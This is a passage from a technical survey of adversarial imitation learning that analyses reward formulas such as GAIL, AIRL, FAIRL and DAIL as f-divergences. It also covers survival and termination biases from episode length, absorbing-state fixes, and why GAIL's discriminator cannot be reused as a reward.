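| Jensen–Shannon, as Ho and Ermon define it | x log x − (1 + x) log((1 + x)/2) | log(1 + x) − log 2 | −log(1 − D) |
| Reverse KL | −log x | log x − 1 | log D − log(1 − D) |
| Forward KL | x log x | x | D/(1 − D) |

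Ho and Ermon's reward and the logit both pass. For forward KL, however, the rule gives x itself and not FAIRL's −x log x.

The rule also works in reverse, from a reward to a divergence. Differentiating it gives r′(x) = x f″(x), or

f″(x) = r′(x)/x

A function is convex when its second derivative is never negative. So any reward that increases with x follows the gradient of some f-divergence, but a reward that decreases with x over some range does not follow the gradient of any f-divergence.

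The reward log D always increases with x, so it corresponds to a divergence. Integrating twice and choosing the constants so that f(1) = 0 gives f(x) = (1 + x) log((1 + x)/(2x)). This is twice the KL divergence from an equal mixture of expert and learner to the expert alone. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) identifies the same divergence behind the log D objective that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for image generators. The paper names it the softened reverse KL, although Chirra and colleagues later list it as unnamed. It also shows that the divergence behaves much like reverse KL, favouring realistic samples over varied ones.

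### Why FAIRL's reward is different

Ghasemipour and colleagues based f-MAX, a general method, on a formula for f-divergences that uses a trained function T. The learner's reward is f*(T), where f* is the convex conjugate of f. When T is optimal, this reward equals x f′(x) − f(x), so f-MAX follows the rule for every f-divergence, including forward KL.

Ghasemipour and colleagues nevertheless ruled out forward KL. They calculated the learner's average reward when every pair pays x:

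Σ ρ_π × (ρ_E/ρ_π) = Σ ρ_E = 1

The average is 1 for every policy, and they concluded that the reward contains no training signal. But this calculation updates x whenever the policy changes, while a policy step keeps x fixed. In the earlier example, the learner flips a coin and the expert steers three times in four. If x stays at its values for the coin-flipping learner, that learner averages 1 per step, while the expert's policy would average 1.46. The learner can therefore raise its reward by becoming more like the expert.

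FAIRL instead uses the reward −x log x. The paper's appendix proves that this reward, averaged over the learner's behaviour, equals minus the forward KL divergence. The proof establishes this equality at the current policy, but a policy step depends on how the return changes when the policy changes while the reward stays fixed. The FAIRL reward is −f(x), which lacks the x f′(x) term.

The missing term can reverse the direction of learning. These are the fixed rewards for the coin-flipping robot:

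| State and action | Density ratio x, the rule's reward for forward KL | FAIRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| On the line, steer | 2.00 | −1.39 |
| On the line, coast | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Off the line, steer | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Off the line, coast | 0.25 | 0.35 |

FAIRL gives its largest penalty to steering along the line, the behaviour the learner most needs to increase. Under these rewards, the coin-flipping learner averages −0.22 per step, and the expert's policy would average −0.73. A small policy update makes coasting more likely in both states, which moves the learner further from the expert. The problem also occurs when the learner nearly matches the expert. A pair that the learner visits 10% less often than the expert gets a FAIRL reward of −0.12, and a pair it visits 10% more often gets 0.09.

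Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that the formula has an unusual shape, because it rewards visits to pairs where the expert has slightly less occupancy than the learner and severely punishes visits to pairs where the expert has more. They interpret this to mean that the learner covers the expert's behaviour from the outside in. The robot example doesn't support that interpretation when the discriminator is perfect and policy steps are small.

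In their experiments, though, FAIRL worked well. With four demonstrations on the simulated Ant task, it scored 6,607, compared with 6,024 for AIRL and 82 for behavioural cloning. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 7,924, 8,043 and −62 respectively. FAIRL may have worked well because its reward rises with D until D reaches 0.27, so it still guides the learner in the right direction when D is close to 0 for nearly everything the learner does. The results also depended on tuning, for which the researchers tried 16 combinations of settings for each task and number of demonstrations. On Ant, AIRL did well over a wider range of these settings than FAIRL did.

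These experiments were meant to explain why adversarial methods outperform cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence between action probabilities, so its weakness could come from the direction of the KL or from its failure to match the states the expert visits. Ghasemipour and colleagues reasoned that because FAIRL also minimises forward KL but beats cloning, matching states must account for most of the advantage. Their conclusion may well be right, but FAIRL is weak evidence for it because its policy steps don't follow the forward KL gradient.

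Bourdrez and colleagues provide a better test of forward KL because they use x as the reward. Their policy controls a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. The policy leaves the generator unchanged and chooses settings such as how much fresh noise to add at each stage. A discriminator compares the partly cleaned images to real images with added noise. The discriminator's density ratios stay fixed during policy updates.

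They trained policies with forward and reverse KL in eight combinations of image dataset and type of control. In all eight, forward KL had higher recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover, and reverse KL had equal or higher precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are. The differences were at most 1.4 percentage points, but they match what theory predicts for the two divergences. So the reward x can train a policy, at least when the training also normalises rewards and limits the size of each policy update, as theirs did.

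### The 2021 comparison

Orsini and colleagues compared all four formulas in their large 2021 study, which covered ten tasks. Five were simulated locomotion tasks, and three required a simulated five-fingered hand to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The demonstrations for these eight tasks came from trained policies. The other two tasks repeated the door and hammer tasks with human demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

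The researchers randomly varied dozens of design choices at once so that the results would not depend on one favourable configuration. They scored each agent by its average return throughout training, which favours fast learners. They then compared formulas by the 95th percentile of the scores of agents using each one. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

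FAIRL did so much worse than the other formulas in the first round of more than 120,000 agents that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the main round. The gap was mostly due to its results with off-policy algorithms. Clipping large rewards helped FAIRL considerably, so they suspected that its exponential term caused the problem. Even with the logit limited to 10, as in the original FAIRL experiments, the reward can reach about −220,000. The wrong gradient may also have contributed, but they didn't test for this.

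In the main round, log D did slightly worse overall than the logit and −log(1 − D). The logit did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. On tasks where episodes could end early, the sign of the reward also affected the results, because it can encourage longer or shorter episodes.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that −log(1 − D) suits human demonstrations because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. A learner may be unable to match a human's behaviour exactly. In the door task, for example, the human could stop early and the learner could not. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never visits, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks, and the researchers caution against drawing general conclusions from them.

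Arulkumaran and Lillrank's smaller study did not find FAIRL clearly worse. They gave each method the same tuning budget on four simulated locomotion tasks and trained it with PPO, which learns almost entirely from data collected by the current policy. FAIRL scored higher than AIRL on three tasks, including Ant (499 against 270), but far lower on HalfCheetah (−1,411 against 24). They could not rank the adversarial methods because they had five training runs per method and results varied widely between runs. Their findings are compatible with those of Orsini and colleagues, who found FAIRL weakest with off-policy algorithms. The results don't help to choose between the logit and −log(1 − D), because they used the logit for both GAIL and AIRL.

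### A formula found by a language model

People derived the four formulas from theory or proposed them by hand. Chirra and colleagues instead searched for a formula by testing how well each candidate trained a learner. They used Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

The search started with the four formulas above. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received 20 pairs of existing formulas with their scores and wrote a new formula, as code, for each pair. The researchers trained 16 learners with each new formula and kept the ten best for the next generation. They measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, which is the smallest average distance that the learner's state-action pairs must move to match the expert's. The search tried 200 candidates in three hours.

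The best one was

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(h) × (tanh(h) + 1)

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). In the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised returns by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas.

The reward sigmoid(h) × 0.5 × (tanh(h) + 1) is D multiplied by a steeper sigmoid of h, since sigmoid(h) is D and 0.5 × (tanh(h) + 1) is sigmoid(2h). It lies between 0 and 1, with values of 0.001, 0.25 and 0.89 when D is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

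DAIL clearly outperformed all four older formulas on two other MinAtar games. On five simulated control tasks, it had the highest mean score, but the logit had a slightly higher median and did better on Reacher. DAIL also kept its lead over GAIL in Space Invaders when the learner used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, DAIL scored from 0.63 on Reacher to 1.65 on Hopper across the control tasks. A perfect imitator would score 1, so returns don't measure only how closely the learner matches the expert. For another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, the rule gives the reward √x − 1. This reward came close to DAIL on most control tasks and beat it on two, but it did no better than a random policy on the two MinAtar games.

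DAIL's advantage over GAIL also depends on the discriminator's regularisation. Across the three MinAtar games, DAIL scored higher than GAIL with three of the five regularisation options and lower with the other two, one of which was no regularisation.

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's success to how little it rewards poor behaviour. During training in Space Invaders, most logits fell between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random play. At h = −2, −log(1 − D) gives a reward of 0.13, which is 18% of its reward for a perfect match. DAIL gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward for a perfect match. When they tested each factor of the formula separately, the steeper sigmoid(2h) did better than D alone, and the full formula did best. This ranking fits their explanation, but they made the comparison only in the game used for the search.

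The paper states that DAIL's formula does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and therefore has no theoretical guarantee. The rule gives a different answer. In terms of the density ratio, the reward is

r(x) = x³/((1 + x)(1 + x²))

Both of its factors, D and sigmoid(2h), increase with x, so r does too, and a matching convex function must exist. Solving x f′(x) − f(x) = r(x) with f(1) = 0 gives

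f(x) = (x/4) × [log(1 + x²) − 2 log(1 + x) + 2 arctan x + log 2 − π/2]

Under the idealised conditions of a perfect discriminator and episodes of equal length, small policy updates using DAIL's reward lower an f-divergence that is zero only when the learner matches the expert. The same is true of GAIL's reward and the logit reward.

The disagreement comes from two ways of turning a divergence into a reward, both in the paper's appendix. The first sets the reward to −f(x) and produces FAIRL. The second produces GAIL's reward and the logit, and is equivalent to the rule. DAIL's formula does not fit the first, because f would not be convex when x is small. But the first gives the correct value of the divergence without the correct gradient, so it is the wrong test for a reward that stays fixed during a policy step.

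Chirra and colleagues repeated the search in Space Invaders, and three of the five best formulas from that run break the rule because they rise to a peak at a logit between about 1.5 and 3.5 and then fall. Under those formulas, a learner that badly neglects some of the expert's behaviour can earn less reward for correcting that neglect than for repeating behaviour it already gets nearly right.

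## Hidden bonuses for long or short episodes

Adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length. In many tasks, episode length varies. An episode of Hopper ends when the one-legged robot falls over, and an episode of a reaching task may end when the arm touches its target. The learner's actions then affect how many rewards it collects, so a positive constant acts as a bonus for long episodes and a negative constant as a penalty on them.

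Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. Under −log(1 − D), each step gives a reward of 0.69, so with a discount of 0.99, a 10-step episode returns 6.6 and a 100-step episode returns 43.9. Under log D, the same episodes return −6.6 and −43.9. Training the discriminator changes the sizes of these rewards but not their signs. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the bonus for long episodes survival bias and the bonus for short ones termination bias. Both arise because standard implementations effectively assign zero reward to every step after an episode ends. Zero is the lowest possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the highest possible under log D.

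### A loop that pays better than the expert's route

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: s1, s2 and a goal. The expert goes from s1 to s2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner goes from s1 to s2, back to s1, to s2 again and then to the goal.

The expert's data has two steps, each making up half of it. The learner takes four steps, two of them from s1 to s2. Ignoring the discount, the formula D = a/(a + b) gives the following outputs and rewards.

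| Step | Expert's share | Learner's share | Best D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two routes return

copying the expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

looping once: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but this doesn't change the result of the comparison. The discriminator correctly rates the backward step as one the expert never takes, but the formula's lowest possible reward is zero. The learner therefore loses only a little to discounting when it steps back, and then gets the reward for going from s1 to s2 again. Copying the expert would give a higher return only if the reward for the final step were about 50 times that for the first, or, with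 the rewards in the table, if γ were below about 0.73.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove the incentive to loop. When the learner copies the expert exactly, D is 1/2 for both of the expert's steps. Copying then has a return of 1.38 and looping once has a return of 2.05, even if the backward step still gets zero reward. Ho and Ermon's matching result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every policy has the same total occupancy. Here the expert's discounted total is 1.99 steps and the looping learner's is 3.94.

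The problem also occurs in environments with more than three states. Jena and colleagues consider an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for any other. A learner can copy all but the last step of the expert's route and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and most values used in practice are close to 1.

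Kostrikov and colleagues found the same failure on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered the gripper to record 600 demonstrations, which the learner received without the usual thinning. The learner failed completely with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

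### High scores without an expert

The same bias helps the learner in tasks where longer episodes are better. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper by replacing GAIL's discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The learner had no demonstrations and received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

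None of that score came from imitation. But the reward's sign doesn't fully explain GAIL's success. GAIL matched the expert on Hopper in 2016, while a constant reward fell far short. The sign also can't explain why GAIL succeeded on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

Jena and colleagues ran the opposite control, with a constant reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, per step. In an empty grid room where reaching the goal ends the episode, the learner succeeded in every test run. In another task, the room has four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The learner still succeeded in 38% of runs. Jena and colleagues explain that it goes to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time.

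Different implementations of GAIL can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this with two tasks based on the three-state example. In both, the learner can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step earns +1 in the first task, so the expert keeps the episode going, and −1 in the second, so the expert ends it. Two open-source versions of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random actions in the second. A third version did the reverse. Each version had demonstrations from an optimal expert for both tasks, but its bias outweighed them in the task it failed.

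### Why the logit reward can end episodes early

The logit is positive when D is above one half and negative when D is below one half. In the three-state example, it gives the backward step an unlimited penalty, which removes the incentive to loop. When the learner matches the expert, the reward is zero at every step, so the length of the episode does not affect the total reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues point out, however, that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from an expert, so most of the learner's rewards are negative early in training. If D is 0.1 at every step, the logit is −2.20. Without discounting, a walking robot that stays up for 100 steps collects −220, while one that falls after 10 steps collects −22. Falling sooner is then a much easier way to raise the return than imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that this leads to poor policies and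 unstable training in tasks that reward survival.

The DAIL experiments by Chirra and colleagues fit this account. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps in their simulated control tasks but let episodes in the MinAtar games end early. The logit did slightly better than −log(1 − D) in the control tasks, but the logit and log D both did poorly in the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because both formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourage the learner to end the game.

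They didn't test the effect of the sign separately, but it may also explain why the squared Hellinger reward, √x − 1, did well in the control tasks and failed in the games. This reward is negative wherever the learner visits a state-action pair more often than the expert does. Without the −1, it would be positive everywhere and, if all episodes had equal length, would still minimise the same divergence. DAIL's own reward is always positive, so part of its lead over the logit in these games may be a survival bonus. Its lead over −log(1 − D) needs another explanation, since that reward is also always positive.

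### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for what follows the end of an episode instead of assuming zero. Their method, DAC, does this with an absorbing state:

1. When an episode reaches a terminal state, change its last recorded transition so that it leads to the absorbing state.
2. Add one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself.
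3. Add an extra number to every state, equal to 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. Set the absorbing state's remaining numbers to 0.
4. Process the demonstrations and the learner's episodes in the same way, and train the discriminator on both.
5. Compute the absorbing state's reward from the discriminator's output, as for any other state, and include it in the return.

If r_abs is the reward for each step in the absorbing state, the return from the last real step is now

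r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_abs/(1 − γ)

When the expert finishes its task but the learner takes too long, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the expert, and finishing becomes more valuable. When the learner falls over and the expert doesn't, D is low for the absorbing state. With the logit or log D as the reward, falling then leads to endless penalties instead of stopping them.

The repair also makes every policy's total occupancy equal again. In the three-state example, both totals are now 100.

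| Step | Expert's occupancy | Looping learner's occupancy | Best D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 to the goal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| Absorbing state | 98.01 | 96.06 | 0.505 | 0.703 |

Copying the expert now returns 70.03 and looping once returns 69.05, so the expert's route has the higher return even though every reward is still zero or more. DAC stores one absorbing step per episode, not a hundred, and with that sampling the returns are 97.7 for copying the expert and 96.4 for looping once.

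On the Kuka tasks, DAC learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations on which the unrepaired method had failed. Orsini and colleagues tested the repair more widely. In five of their ten tasks, episodes end early when the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, so better behaviour leads to longer episodes. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, but adding the state removed that advantage. They conclude that the advantage came largely from the reward's sign and call the absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length.

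Researchers disagree about how to calculate the absorbing state's value. The sum r_abs/(1 − γ) is exact, but Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used it than when the reinforcement learning algorithm estimated the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact sum successfully. It learns action values directly, without a separate discriminator, and aims for one fixed reward on expert data and another on the learner's. The fixed rewards may explain the difference, because the exact sum multiplies any fluctuation in a discriminator's output by 100 when γ = 0.99.

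Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond adversarial methods. In their test task, a point has to reach a central area without entering a zone that ends the episode. IQ-Learn, the method they build on, assigns the absorbing state a value of zero, and its learner couldn't reach the centre consistently. With the corrected value, the learner solved the task.

### Neutral rewards and tasks with several endings

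Jena and colleagues propose a simpler solution that leaves the environment unchanged and uses a reward that can be positive or negative. They call such formulas neutral reward functions and give the logit as their example. They again assume an ideal discriminator, so the reward is now R for an expert action and −R for any other. Each detour loses at least as much reward as the learner can regain by returning to the expert's route, so looping never yields more than finishing. Ending the episode with a wrong action also lowers the total, because the final reward is −R instead of R.

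They tested this on five grid tasks with 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The first two end only in success, while the other three can also end in failure, when the learner opens a wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order or touches lava. The table gives the share of test runs that succeeded.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
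| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The logit had the best results, but its lead over log D is small for an experiment with three training runs per method. The failures of −log(1 − D) are much clearer evidence, because episodes with that reward always ran to the time limit.

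These results don't refute Kostrikov and colleagues' warning about the logit. The ideal discriminator rewards the learner for expert actions from the start, whereas the warning concerns the period before the learner has found any. The learner should also finish quickly in all five tasks, so a bias towards ending episodes early does less harm than it would in Hopper. The experiment supports using the logit in tasks with a goal to reach, but doesn't establish that it is unbiased in every task.

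DAC's low score with four doors shows a weakness in the absorbing-state repair. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the learner collects the same later rewards whichever door it opens. In the three-state example, the absorbing state contributes 68.9 of the expert's return of 70.03. If s1 also had a wrong exit with no reward, a learner that took it immediately would still get a return of 69.6 under the same rewards. The discriminator can penalise the wrong exit, but that penalty is small compared with the rewards that follow. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so their figures may not apply to the original. They also object that DAC requires changes to the environment and learns more slowly.

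Drones face the same difficulty, because reaching the goal and hitting a tree both end the flight. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone planner with a method based on LS-IQ. They first gave the absorbing state a reward of 2 on expert data and −2 on the learner's. Training was unstable because the drone could earn high rewards at terminal states even when dangerously close to obstacles. They then changed the 2 to 0 and used the exact sum for the absorbing state's value. In the densest simulated forest, the drone then flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for standard LS-IQ. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Choosing 0 and −2 by hand also brings back some of the task-specific tuning that a learned absorbing reward was supposed to avoid.

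### Episodes of fixed length

A more drastic solution is to make every episode last the same number of steps. A robot that falls stays on the floor until time runs out, and an arm that reaches its block waits there. Adding a constant to the reward then doesn't change which policy is best.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library that includes GAIL and AIRL, recommends evaluating algorithms on fixed-length episodes because the rule for ending an episode contains information about the task. Hopper's episodes, for example, end when the robot falls, which reveals that falling is bad. Knowing the sign of the reward is enough to solve CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and MountainCar, where it drives a car up a hill. An algorithm with the right sign built into its reward can therefore beat an unbiased one without learning more from the expert. *imitation* (2022),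 the paper on the library, gives the same advice and notes that episodes of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations.

Absorbing states don't remove this information. A discriminator can learn that the expert never enters the absorbing state, and the learner can work out from that alone that it should stay upright. The documentation describes absorbing states as giving all algorithms equal access to the leaked information. By default, the library blocks GAIL and AIRL training on tasks with variable episode lengths, though users can override the check. One accepted exception is a task where the ending reveals little about the behaviour to be learned, such as one where a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over.

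Fixed-length episodes slow training by including steps where the learner's actions no longer matter, which early endings would cut out. Chirra and colleagues left the MinAtar games at variable length because fixing it made performance significantly worse. For such tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues' constant discriminator is an easy control to run. It measures how much the learner can score from the sign of the reward alone, and only a score above that level is evidence of imitation.

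## Why GAIL's final discriminator cannot be reused, and what AIRL changes

In theory, GAIL's training ends with a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. The reward derived from this discriminator is constant, so if all episodes have the same length, every policy gets the same return, including one that acts at random. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) rejects GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason.

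### Rewards that correct one particular learner

Using a copy of the discriminator from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem, because that copy compares the expert with the learner as it was then. In the line-following robot example, suppose the expert steers with probability 0.75 in both states. The table gives the best discriminator's logits against three learners. The last row shows how often a new robot would steer if it trained to completion with those logits as fixed rewards, plus the usual entropy bonus.

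| State and action | Learner steers 50% of the time | Learner steers 75% | Learner steers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, steer | 0.69 | 0 | −0.32 |
| On the line, coast | −0.41 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Off the line, steer | −0.29 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Off the line, coast | −1.39 | 0 | 1.83 |
| New robot's steering rate | 87% | 50% | 13% |

If the learner steers too little, the discriminator rewards steering, and a new robot trained on that reward steers too much. If the learner steers too much, the discriminator rewards coasting, and the new robot hardly steers at all. When the learner matches the expert, only the entropy bonus is left, so the new robot steers or coasts with equal probability. These rewards work during GAIL's training because the discriminator updates as the learner changes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, makes the general point that GAIL's logit,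 which depends on the current policy, is not a reward for the task.

In practice, training stops before the learner matches the expert exactly, so the final discriminator's output is not perfectly constant. But the remaining variation reflects that learner's errors and the discriminator's own, which a new learner will not share.

Kang also rules out recovering the reward by fitting some Q after training and solving for r. The equation r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] gives the reward if Q is the expert's true value function, but matching occupancies constrains only the average error in this equation over the states the policy visits. Q can be too high in some places and too low in others while the average error is zero. Recovering a reward this way requires a training objective that enforces the equation at individual state-action pairs.

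### The reward in GAIL's theory

GAIL leaves no reward at the end of training, even though Ho and Ermon derived it from inverse reinforcement learning, which does infer one. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi et al., 2017) explains why this happens in image generation. Suppose the generator already matches the data, but the discriminator still scores some samples above others. Those scores are the generator's only training signal, so its next update favours the higher-scoring samples and breaks the match. The match can therefore last only if the discriminator gives every sample the same score.

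A second training signal removes this restriction. Dai and colleagues replace the classifier with a function that assigns each sample a cost, and they give the generator an entropy bonus. At the optimum, the generator still matches the data, but the cost of a sample x is −log p(x) plus a constant, where p(x) is its probability in the data. The cost pushes the generator toward common samples, while the entropy bonus pushes it toward variety, and these effects cancel exactly when the generator matches the data.

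Before Ho and Ermon add a penalty on the reward, their problem has the same structure because its objective includes the policy's entropy. For the robot, one solution is the reward log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. This reward is −0.29 for steering and −1.39 for coasting. A new robot trained on it with the entropy bonus steers 75% of the time, like the expert. The theory's optimal reward is therefore informative even when the learner matches the expert exactly.

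The trained discriminator loses this information because GAIL's penalty ties the reward to a classifier's output, which is 1/2 when the learner matches the expert. Restoring the entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon mostly left out, doesn't fully solve the problem. Dai and colleagues show that adding an entropy term to the original GAN cannot give both an exact match and an informative discriminator. In GAIL, if the discriminator were flat, only the entropy bonus would influence the learner, which would become more random than the expert until the discriminator's rewards balanced the bonus.

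### Putting the policy's probability into the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to keep the information by changing the form of the discriminator. For most image generators, the probability of producing a particular image is hard to calculate, but a policy outputs the probability of each action. An ordinary discriminator estimates the whole ratio between expert and learner from samples, even though the learner's half is available exactly.

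Finn and colleagues put the available half into the formula. Let τ be a trajectory and π(τ) the product of the policy's action probabilities along it. Their discriminator is

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ))

where f is a trained function. The best discriminator has the form a/(a + b), with a for the expert and b for the learner. Since π(τ) already supplies b, exp f(τ) has to equal the expert's probability of τ. The best f is the same whatever the learner does.

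For example, the expert robot steers three times in a row with probability 0.42. A learner that steers 50% of the time does so with probability 0.125, which gives D = 0.77. A learner that steers 90% of the time does so with probability 0.73, which gives D = 0.37. When the learner matches the expert, D = 0.5. In all three cases, f is log 0.42, or −0.86.

In code, the change is to subtract log π(τ) from the input to the classifier's final sigmoid. Finn and colleagues suggest that training may also become more stable, since the optimal f no longer depends on the generator. They describe GAIL's cost function as implicit in the discriminator and impossible to recover.

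### The equivalence with maximum entropy IRL

Finn and colleagues also showed that training this network amounts to a form of maximum entropy IRL. When the outcome of each action is certain, the maximum entropy model gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the sum of the learned rewards along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories. IRL adjusts the rewards to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

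Z is hard to compute because it sums over all possible trajectories, and even the line-following robot, with two actions, has about 10³⁰ trajectories of 100 steps. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates Z by importance sampling, drawing trajectories from a policy q and averaging exp(R(τ))/q(τ). If q were proportional to exp(R), every sample would give the correct Z. The method therefore alternates between improving the reward and training q to maximise reward plus entropy, which moves q closer to that distribution. The estimate is very noisy if q misses trajectories with high rewards, so the method mixes demonstrations into the samples.

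To connect the two methods, Finn and colleagues write f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z and treat Z as another number for the discriminator to learn. Their argument has three steps:

1. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E[exp R(τ)/m(τ)]. The average covers an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner trajectories, and m(τ) = ½ exp R(τ)/Z + ½ π(τ) estimates the density of that mixture. This is guided cost learning's estimate of Z.
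2. With this Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of guided cost learning's loss. Both raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower the reward of trajectories that the current model considers probable.
3. The policy's reward is the logit, R(τ) − log Z − log π(τ). The term log Z is a constant during the policy's update, and −log π(τ) averages to the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises reward plus entropy, as q does in guided cost learning.

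Training the discriminator thus fits the reward, and training the policy improves the sampler that estimates Z.

The equivalence depends on m(τ), which uses the model's current estimate in place of the expert's true density. Early in training that estimate is poor, and so are the importance weights based on it. Ni and colleagues conclude that this method and its successor, AIRL, match maximum entropy IRL only at the global optimum, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator is also optimal. The equivalence therefore describes the reward at the end of a successful run better than it describes the updates during training.

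### Why the trajectory version failed

Finn and colleagues' paper was purely theoretical. Fu and colleagues implemented its method, which they call generative adversarial network guided cost learning (GAN-GCL), and compared it with GAIL and AIRL. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations by an expert trained on the true reward. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Task | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
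|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| HalfCheetah | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer, it did about as well as random actions, which scored −11.5.

Fu and colleagues blame the use of whole trajectories, which makes the estimates vary too much. In the robot example, the correct logit for a single step by the coin-flipping learner averages −0.14, so a typical D is about 0.46, appropriately close to 0.5. Over 100 steps the logits add up to about −14.4, and D falls to roughly one in 1.8 million. The importance weights also become erratic. Two runs whose logits differ by one standard deviation have weights that differ by a factor of about 240, so a few runs that happen to have large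 weights dominate the average.

Fu and colleagues also found that a trajectory discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal. With 50 demonstrations, a classifier of whole trajectories has only 50 positive examples, few enough for a neural network to memorise. If each demonstration has 1,000 steps, a classifier of single steps has 50,000 positive examples, although neighbouring steps resemble each other.

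### AIRL's single-step discriminator

AIRL keeps Finn and colleagues' idea but applies it to one step at a time. If f(τ) is a sum of one-step terms, the trajectory's logit is, up to a constant, the sum over all steps of

f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Fu and colleagues use one term of this sum as the logit of a classifier for single state-action pairs. Setting log D − log(1 − D) equal to it and solving for D gives

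D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

AIRL's training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the network outputs f and the program computes π(a|s) from the current policy. The policy's reward is the logit, f − log π. In each state, the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises the return under f plus an entropy bonus, and a fully trained policy is soft-optimal for f.

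When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 and the policy's reward is zero everywhere, just as with GAIL's logit. But D = 1/2 now requires exp f = π, and π is the expert's policy at this point, so

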